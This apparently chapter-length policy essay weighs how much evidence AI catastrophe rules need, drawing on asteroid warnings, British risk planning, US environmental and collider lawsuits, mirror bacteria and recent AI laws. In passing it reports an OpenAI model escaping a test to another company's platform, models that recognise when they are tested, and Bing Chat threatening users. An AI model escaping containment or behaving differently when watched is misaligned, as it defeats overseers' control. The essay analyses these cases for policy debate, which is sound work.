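Officials could prepare now and restrict later if the evidence worsens. Suppose a warning comes early enough for them to switch in half of the cases where the danger is catastrophic. With a warning, they would lose $41 trillion instead of $60 trillion, counting the $1 trillion already spent on preparation. The average loss across all the catastrophic cases would fall to $50.5 trillion, and preparing first would be better than restricting immediately until p reaches about 73%. The plan depends on officials recognising the warning in time, which is easier if they have agreed beforehand what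 would count as one.

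## How much evidence should policymakers require before acting?

Policymakers who act early may waste money or do harm, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues describe this evidence dilemma, and so does the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which a United Nations body published in July 2026.

The dilemma is harder for AI than for most technologies because AI changes faster than laws do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of these tasks kept tripling every year, a law that took three years to pass would apply to systems that could handle tasks of more than 13 hours.

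Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models retrained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Companies know more than outsiders about how their systems behave and keep much of that information private.

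The amount of evidence policymakers need depends on the action they are considering. Suppose a danger has a 0.5% chance of being real and would cause $1 trillion of damage. A ban that costs $200 billion and would prevent all the damage is worth its cost only if the chance is above 20%. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and would prevent a hundredth of the damage, by giving earlier warning, is worth its cost only above 1%, so neither policy is justified on these figures.

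Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of seeing it if the danger is real by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. Multiplying the initial odds of the danger by this ratio gives the updated odds. The odds start at 1 to 199, so evidence with a ratio of 2 raises them to about 1 to 99, which is enough for the reporting rule. The ban needs odds of 1 to 4, which requires a ratio of about 50. A policymaker who demands strong evidence for the ban can therefore consistently accept the reporting rule on much weaker evidence.

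### Reasons that other people can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a high bar for evidence on grounds of political legitimacy as well as accuracy. In AI as Normal Technology, they imagine predicting an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without seeing their evidence. A government that uses a forecast to restrict people owes an explanation, unlike a person who offers odds on a horse race. They hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

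This resembles John Rawls's idea of public reason, that citizens should justify coercive laws to one another with reasons they could all accept. Rawls let them appeal to science where its conclusions are not controversial, but forecasts of extinction are clearly controversial.

The objection is strongest when a policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the cost than others. Restrictions on open releases of AI models, for example, would greatly harm researchers and small companies that rely on such models, and officials would have to tell them that the reason was a speculative future danger. The objection would stand even if the forecast later proved correct, because officials could not have justified the restrictions at the time.

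But the people exposed to a danger can make a similar complaint. A company that releases a powerful system because it believes the system is safe imposes a risk on other people, who may reasonably reject that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle limits what the state may do to the company but doesn't address the risks the company imposes on others.

Governments also often act on disputed forecasts. Central banks raise interest rates, which puts some people out of work, because of inflation forecasts that other economists reject. But central banks have a record of past predictions and can reverse the decision within months. Policymakers who adopt a permanent restriction to prevent extinction have no such record and can't reverse the decision that quickly.

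The legitimacy argument rules out saying "experts put the risk at 10%, so you must stop", but officials may still be able to explain how a danger would arise and why a rule would reduce it. People can examine that explanation without agreeing on a number.

### Ball's criticism of the autumn of 2026

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) also asked for reasons after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, another researcher at the company, had supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball thinks both were sincere. But when CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and reached another company's platform. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether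 that was all. Hubinger's figure seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

An endorsement from an eminent scientist does not supply the reasons an estimate lacks. In Prospect, Ball describes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter responding only with shock. Ball is just as sceptical of Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Such forecasts matter for policy because opponents of restricting AI often argue that restrictions would sacrifice future cures. A government that requires strong evidence for speculative harms should require it for speculative benefits too.

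Ball also objects to describing the OpenAI model as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On this account, the incident is quite good evidence that a leading company had poor security, but weak evidence that AI will escape human control. A legislator could share all of Ball's doubts about extinction and still want rules on how companies contain the systems they test.

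### When a demand for evidence gets in its own way

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the veto as part of a wider movement for basing AI policy on evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before passing any rules can prevent governments from getting it.

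Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is about process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is also a reason to adopt process rules that make companies disclose more.

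The available evidence partly reflects what companies choose to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers may also advise companies not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in court.

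A lack of reported harm is much more reassuring when someone was required to look for harm and report it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's system has caused a serious incident. If companies disclose only one such incident in ten, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If a law made them disclose nine in ten, hearing nothing would lower it to about 1%.

A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If every flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine straight successes would still happen about 39% of the time. But Challenger is an awkward example for Casper and colleagues, because managers had direct evidence of the danger and discounted it. Engineers had already seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights and had warned against launching in the cold.

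Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI risk with the tobacco industry's calls for more evidence on smoking, but the two cases differ in how much evidence existed. They set recent statements about AI beside testimony from 1965, and the two sound very alike. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the industry and wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". By 1965, however, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies were denying existing evidence, whereas people who ask for evidence that AI could cause extinction are often asking for something that nobody has.

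Industry influence is still a reasonable worry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US agencies, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. An agency that cannot collect its own evidence is more exposed to such capture.

### Rules that produce evidence

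Some people on each side of this dispute want similar rules. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release and disclose their safety practices. They also want systems for reporting harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They see expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to seek evidence faster. One co-author, Narayanan, is a leading critic of extinction forecasts, yet he supports collecting evidence that might one day prove them right.

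Someone also has to put the evidence together. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* proposes that policymakers help scientists work towards a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulation and comparison with past cases as evidence, as well as observed harm. They note that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. This standard is sensible, but claims about a weapon based on undiscovered physics would still not meet it, because no tested theory describes such a weapon.

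Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering the largest models with the government, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a national institute to study AI. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have since called for more such measures and begun to introduce them, though too recently for anyone to know how well they work.

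Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden on companies. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That may be true of one form, but 15 requirements together could be hard for a small developer to manage. They reply that the large companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts voluntarily. That supports applying the rules to large companies, but it doesn't show which rules should apply to small ones.

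Officials and companies can also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. Many AI companies have published such "if-then commitments". For example, a company might commit to adding stronger security and monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model had reached such a threshold. Acting without proof of danger was fairly cheap for them because they could still sell the model.

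These commitments have weaknesses. Companies write the thresholds themselves and can change them. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply. The tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, such as help with a known virus.

### Carbon dioxide in a tube

Early climate science shows how hard it can be to recognise good evidence before a field has a satisfactory model. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. A few years later his fellow Swede Knut Ångström had an assistant shine infrared radiation through a tube of the gas. Reducing the gas by a third hardly changed how much radiation got through. Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make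 little difference.

Ångström's measurement was roughly right, but his model was wrong because it treated the atmosphere as a single layer. Heat escapes to space from the upper air, which is thin, cold and dry. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes. The air at that greater height is colder and radiates less, so the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives.

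An official in 1901 who insisted on empirical evidence would probably have favored Ångström's experiment over Arrhenius's calculations. The official would have been wrong about the physics, but the mistake would have done little harm. Emissions were small, and Arrhenius himself expected warming to be slow and pleasant. Strict limits on coal would have been hard to justify then, even though the danger was real.

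The argument ended because people collected evidence and improved their models. In the 1950s Gilbert Plass used early computers to calculate how radiation passes through many layers of air, and in 1958 Charles Keeling began measurements in Hawaii that showed carbon dioxide rising. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming. This research cost far less than any serious limit on fossil fuels. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote, point out that scientists looked for damage from global warming because somebody had predicted it.

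Better evidence did not satisfy everyone. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer still called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". People can always ask for one more study, so policymakers have good reason to decide beforehand what finding would be enough to act on.

If arguments about superintelligence are now where climate science was when Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about carbon dioxide, as Nielsen thinks, neither side should be confident, and research is the best investment. But AI researchers may have much less time than climate scientists, who had about 60 years to improve their models while the danger grew slowly. The systems AI researchers study also keep changing, while the physics of the planet stayed the same.

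### A warning about an organism that did not exist

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which were probably at least a decade away. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids and natural DNA is right-handed, but a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

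The scientists' argument was theoretical, but biologists had already tested parts of it. Immune systems recognise invaders partly through molecules that fit together by shape, and a mirror molecule fits badly. Laboratory work had already shown that digestive enzymes break down mirror proteins poorly and that immune systems respond to them weakly. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones. The scientists also argued that mirror bacteria might find enough food to survive. Most natural sugars and amino acids have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and some ordinary bacteria can already live on these.

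"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" asked researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. It did not ask for a ban on making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article so that others could look for mistakes.

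The warning has had some effect. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss it, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The committee only advises governments, so its recommendation is not binding. Much of the debate since has been about where research should stop. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a machine for making mirror proteins that would bring a complete mirror cell much closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose group makes large mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on the molecules themselves.

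This warning was more persuasive than most warnings about AI, partly because anyone with the right training could check the mechanism step by step. The request was also easy to grant, since no industry depended on mirror bacteria and chemists could get most of the expected benefits from mirror molecules. Some of the people who gave the warning also stopped their own research, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell.

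Personal sacrifice alone is not enough evidence to justify acting. Coxon also gave up a job, which is evidence of sincerity, but he gave the public no mechanism to examine. The mirror-life scientists described a mechanism without estimating the probability of disaster, so people can act without such an estimate if the explanation is good and the remedy requires them to give up little. The case would have been much harder if mirror bacteria had already been worth billions of dollars a year, even with the same biology.

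### Do speculative risks distract from present harms?

Ball thinks talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from fraud, child abuse images, copyright infringement and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He credits Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, with pointing out that warnings of extinction may conveniently obscure such harms, whether or not anyone intends this. The warnings may even work as advertising, because they suggest that the product is powerful enough to end civilisation.

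Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their plans beforehand so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various harms. The catastrophic headlines increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

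This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they read about last. But reading a few headlines is not the same as months of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure what governments do. Survey respondents can rate every danger as very serious, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. If it has 20 days for hearings on AI and uses five of them on extinction, it has 15 left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about fraud as before. Budgets are limited in the same way. To find out whether attention to extinction displaces work on other AI risks, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and budgets before and after a surge of attention such as the one that followed Coxon's resignation.

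Institutions do seem to make such trade-offs. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems and left those subjects out, partly because the UN panel was due to consider broader questions. They also observe that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and AI that acts on its own, and place less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. Neither example proves that victims of present harms lost out, since other reports and policies may cover those harms.

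How much the two sets of concerns compete depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report incidents would reveal fraud and deepfakes as well as early signs of worse harms. Better security at OpenAI would have prevented the break-out that Coxon and Ball interpret so differently. But artists seeking payment for copied work need a copyright law, and a legislature busy with a treaty on superintelligence may take longer to pass one.

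## How do laws and governments treat unlikely catastrophes?

Governments will pay to prevent a catastrophe that nobody alive has seen if scientists can calculate its probability. Craters and telescope surveys suggest that an asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any one century is about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of this size, and none is on course to hit within the next century. If the missing 5% are typical, the remaining chance is

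1/5,000 × 5% = 1/100,000.

The search didn't move any asteroids, but it cut the estimated risk twentyfold by showing where most of them were going.

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half of them by then, and is now building an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, for about $1.2 billion. If saving a life is worth $10 million, the telescope has to save 120 expected lives to justify its cost. A 1 in 8,000 chance of helping to prevent an impact that would kill a million people would be enough. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid once they have found it. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

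### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile spotted asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at 1.3%. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, must send a warning once the chance of an impact passes 1%. The network sent *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) to the United Nations space office and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where space agencies coordinate their response to asteroid threats. It also organised further observations around the world, as it does for any object wider than 10 metres that passes the same threshold.

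Crossing 1% also obliged NASA's planetary defence office to notify other parts of the US government (NASA, 2025). Because the asteroid was probably more than 50 metres wide, it reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. No object had been rated so high in twenty years. In 2013, a meteor only about 20 metres across damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.

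The planning group chose to wait. According to a European Space Agency (ESA) blog, it would meet in late April or early May and recommend further action to the United Nations only if the asteroid still seemed to be over 50 metres wide and to have more than a 1% chance of impact. In February the chance passed 3%, above the previous record of 2.7% for the asteroid Apophis, as heise online's *Impact risk just over 3 percent* reports. It then fell quickly, to 0.004% on 24 February according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), so the planning group never had to make a recommendation. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that later observations also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

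This pattern is common, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. Astronomers can narrow down an asteroid's future position only to a region, which shrinks as they collect observations. Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is

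13,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.3%.

If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to about 3.3%. But the Earth has only a 40% chance of being on the shorter line, and if it isn't, the danger disappears. Since 40% of 3.3% is 1.3%, the first estimate was right on the evidence available. While the figure was still climbing, the planning group's chair, Detlef Koschny, told Scientific American that "for now I would not be worried".

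Officials could agree on these thresholds in advance because everyone understood the probabilities in the same way. Three centres calculated the asteroid's path from well-tested laws of motion and got matching results, and further observations were likely to settle the question years before the possible impact. A 1% threshold would not work nearly as well for AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate for extinction was above 1% and the median superforecaster's was below it, so whether anyone had to act would depend on which group's estimate was used.

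### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government compares dangers ranging from floods to terrorist attacks in its National Risk Register, the public version of a more detailed internal assessment. The government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. The accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

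For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials score the harm from 1 to 5 and place the likelihood in one of five bands, the lowest being anything below 0.2%. They assess likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over the next two for deliberate attacks, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster.

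This method lets planners prepare for a serious event without considering ever more extreme scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition, gives "proportionate planning" as the aim. The drawback is that planners discard the extremes before they know how much they contribute to the expected loss. For a danger with a heavy-tailed distribution, as in Weitzman's climate example, they might discard most of the expected loss.

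To include a risk, officials generally need evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year, according to an internal description of the method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. For an attack, they can instead rely on credible evidence that someone has the intent and ability to carry it out. They may leave out a risk if they don't have enough evidence to assess it.

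Britain has about 69 million people, so a danger that would kill all of them and falls just below the threshold has an expected loss of nearly

69,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 690 lives per year.

That is more than 40% of the number who die on British roads. Leaving such a danger out makes sense in a document for emergency planners, since no emergency service could respond to it. But the omission makes the register a poor guide to how much the government should spend on preventing extinction.

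A weapon based on undiscovered physics would fail the test for lack of evidence. The register can still include threats that nobody has identified. One of its most serious entries is "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five years. Officials can estimate that chance because new diseases have caused pandemics many times.

In February 2026, the security minister, Jarvis (2026), was asked whether the register's next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency. Defence Online (2026) reports that the July edition added seven new risks. They include interference in democracy, a cyberattack on water supplies and a failure of digital systems, but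 not a loss of control over AI. The guide mentions AI mainly as a way to launch cyberattacks faster and more easily.

The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. Its AI entry discusses biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs, an arms race between countries and the use of AI to design biological weapons. The entry does not discuss extinction or AI that escapes human control.

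Britain has some preparation even for catastrophes without an entry. The government also plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams. These could help, provided the country was still able to use them.

### Remote harms in American environmental law

US courts have had to decide which unlikely dangers a federal agency must study before it acts. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. In *Trout Unlimited v. Morton* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the statement does not have to discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences".

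From 1978 to 1986, federal regulations required more. An agency that lacked important information, and could not get it at a reasonable cost, had to include a "worst case analysis" and say how likely the worst case was. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality then replaced this requirement, explaining that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. Hansson makes the same objection to arguments from mere possibility. The new rule still covered catastrophes "even if their probability of occurrence is low", but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

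The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State that might have harmed a herd of mule deer. A lower court had ordered a worst-case analysis even though the Council on Environmental Quality had dropped the requirement. The Supreme Court disagreed, because NEPA itself had never required one. It added that an agency could approve the resort without violating NEPA even if every deer died, provided it had properly studied the effects. People can therefore use NEPA to challenge an agency that hasn't properly studied a risk, but not to stop it from accepting a risk it has studied.

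About five weeks before the ruling, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled over ten million gallons of oil off Alaska, overwhelming efforts to contain it. The law journal article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* describes the timing as ironic. The spill shows that planners can badly underestimate a worst case, but it isn't a good argument for studying conjectures, because tankers had run aground before and so the 1986 rule already covered such an accident.

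The council withdrew that rule too in April 2025, when it removed all its NEPA regulations following an order from President Trump (Scarlett, 2025, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*). The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures. Since 2023 the Act has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and it requires new research only if an agency needs it to choose sensibly between alternatives and can get it at a reasonable cost. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what they study. An unlikely catastrophe can still be reasonably foreseeable, but no government-wide regulation now states this explicitly.

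A July 2026 ruling on nuclear power shows how an agency can deal with an unlikely catastrophe when it has data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had classed the environmental effects of severe reactor accidents as "small" when it considered how to renew plants' licences. It accepted that an accident could do great harm, but multiplied that harm by its probability. Environmental groups objected that the commission had not properly accounted for ageing equipment and climate change.

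The court rejected the challenge. Garcia (2026), in *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that the latest estimates were on average about 120 times lower than upper limits that the commission had already classed as small in 1996. The commission expected other factors to raise the risk only four- or fivefold. A margin this wide protects well against inaccurate inputs but less well against a flaw in the argument itself, because a type of accident missing from the model could have any probability.

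An agency that cannot quantify a danger is not always free to ignore it. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), another appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not refuse for that reason alone to consider a terrorist attack on a nuclear fuel storage site in California. Terrorists had already attacked large buildings, so this danger was much more concrete than one from an undiscovered force.

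### The collider lawsuit

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting. They feared that it would make a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole), and that any of these might destroy the Earth. They argued that American agencies had helped to build the collider without first completing the environmental review required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

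Gillmor (2008) dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* that September without ruling on whether the collider was safe. The United States had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor decided that this involvement was not a major federal action, so NEPA did not apply. The plaintiffs had also relied on the European precautionary principle, which was not part of American law. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned people other than physicists, but thought it belonged in politics.

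Wagner appealed and lost again. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Wagner had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. A person needs to show a credible threat of harm, and "speculative fear of future harm" is not enough. Even a real threat would not have helped Wagner, because the court could not control CERN. The ruling does not bind later courts.

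In the nuclear case, people who lived near reactors had standing even though the commission considered severe accidents extremely unlikely, so low probability was not what kept Wagner out of court. The commission agreed that reactors could melt down and had estimated how often, whereas the physicists who reviewed the collider saw no credible way for it to destroy anything.

Someone who sued over a weapon based on unknown physics would probably fare no better than Wagner. They could not describe a credible threat, and a private company's AI research is not a federal action unless an agency funds it heavily or has to approve it. These rules are a reasonable limit on what judges should decide, but they also meant that no American court weighed the evidence about the collider, so the public had to rely on the safety reviews that CERN and Brookhaven commissioned.

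### What AI laws count as a catastrophe

Lawmakers writing AI rules have recently had to define catastrophe. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

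| Law | Harm covered | Ways AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control |
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025: "critical harm" | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |
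| EU AI Act: "systemic risk" | Significant effects on the EU market, with no fixed number of deaths or cost | Any effect of the most advanced capabilities that can spread widely |

California's SB 53 covers only "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to such harm. The New York bill originally referred to "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", but the governor signed it after legislators agreed to amendments that brought its definition into line with California's. The European definition includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security" and society as a whole.

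Suppose a physicist asks an obedient AI for a new way to release energy from ordinary matter, and uses it to build a bomb that kills 10,000 people. The death toll is 200 times California's threshold. If the bomb works through nuclear reactions or spreads radiation, it probably counts as a nuclear or radiological weapon. If it relies on a new force, it may fit none of the categories, because the AI has neither escaped control nor acted without human oversight. Either way, a developer could reasonably say that nobody had foreseen such a bomb.

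The gap also affects whistleblowers, not just the developer's own risk assessment. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but ties this protection to its definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who warned about an unfamiliar kind of weapon might therefore have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

California legislators had considered a broader definition in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as those it listed, which would have included equally severe harm from a new kind of weapon.

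The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broad enough to include an unfamiliar weapon. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. If a model began to produce promising designs for an unfamiliar weapon, a European regulator could reasonably expect its developer to investigate, but the developer would have no duty to prepare for weapons that nobody could foresee.

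Whether a law should include a broad category like this depends on the legal consequences. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Adding "other weapons of comparable severity" to such a law would place little extra burden on developers, since they could monitor their models for dangerous discoveries without guessing what those would be. The same phrase would be much more troubling in a law that let officials ban a model, because they could use it against almost any system they disliked.

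### Proposals in Congress

Anthropic has proposed a strict limit on that power. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the people who evaluated models would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

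Other legislators would put the burden on developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar a company from releasing an advanced AI system unless it took part in a federal testing programme. A company that released one anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government would not have to prove that a particular system was dangerous before requiring the tests.

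The word "imminent" would matter most for scientific discoveries. In early 1939, nobody could have persuaded a court that nuclear fission posed an imminent danger, because the first bomb was more than six years away. But physicists had already published the discovery and could not take it back. If an AI made a similar discovery, the best time to limit its spread might come long before the danger was imminent.

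A strict test is still justified because blocking a model has drawbacks and officials might exaggerate a danger to punish a company. A court would force them to explain their reasons, as Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do. Legislators could keep that protection but replace the word "imminent" with a requirement that officials show a credible mechanism for the harm and explain why waiting would make it harder to prevent. This test would have allowed action against mirror bacteria, which were at least a decade away, but not against a weapon that nobody could describe.

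### A delay without an incident

A company can slow its own AI development without meeting any legal test. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models do what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

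In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors can keep training their own models.

Two or three extra days would give governments almost no time to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its systems harder to steal or easier to control, benefits the forecast does not measure. Outsiders will need to know what the company changed to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic is free to resume training at any time, and its competitors have no duty to wait.
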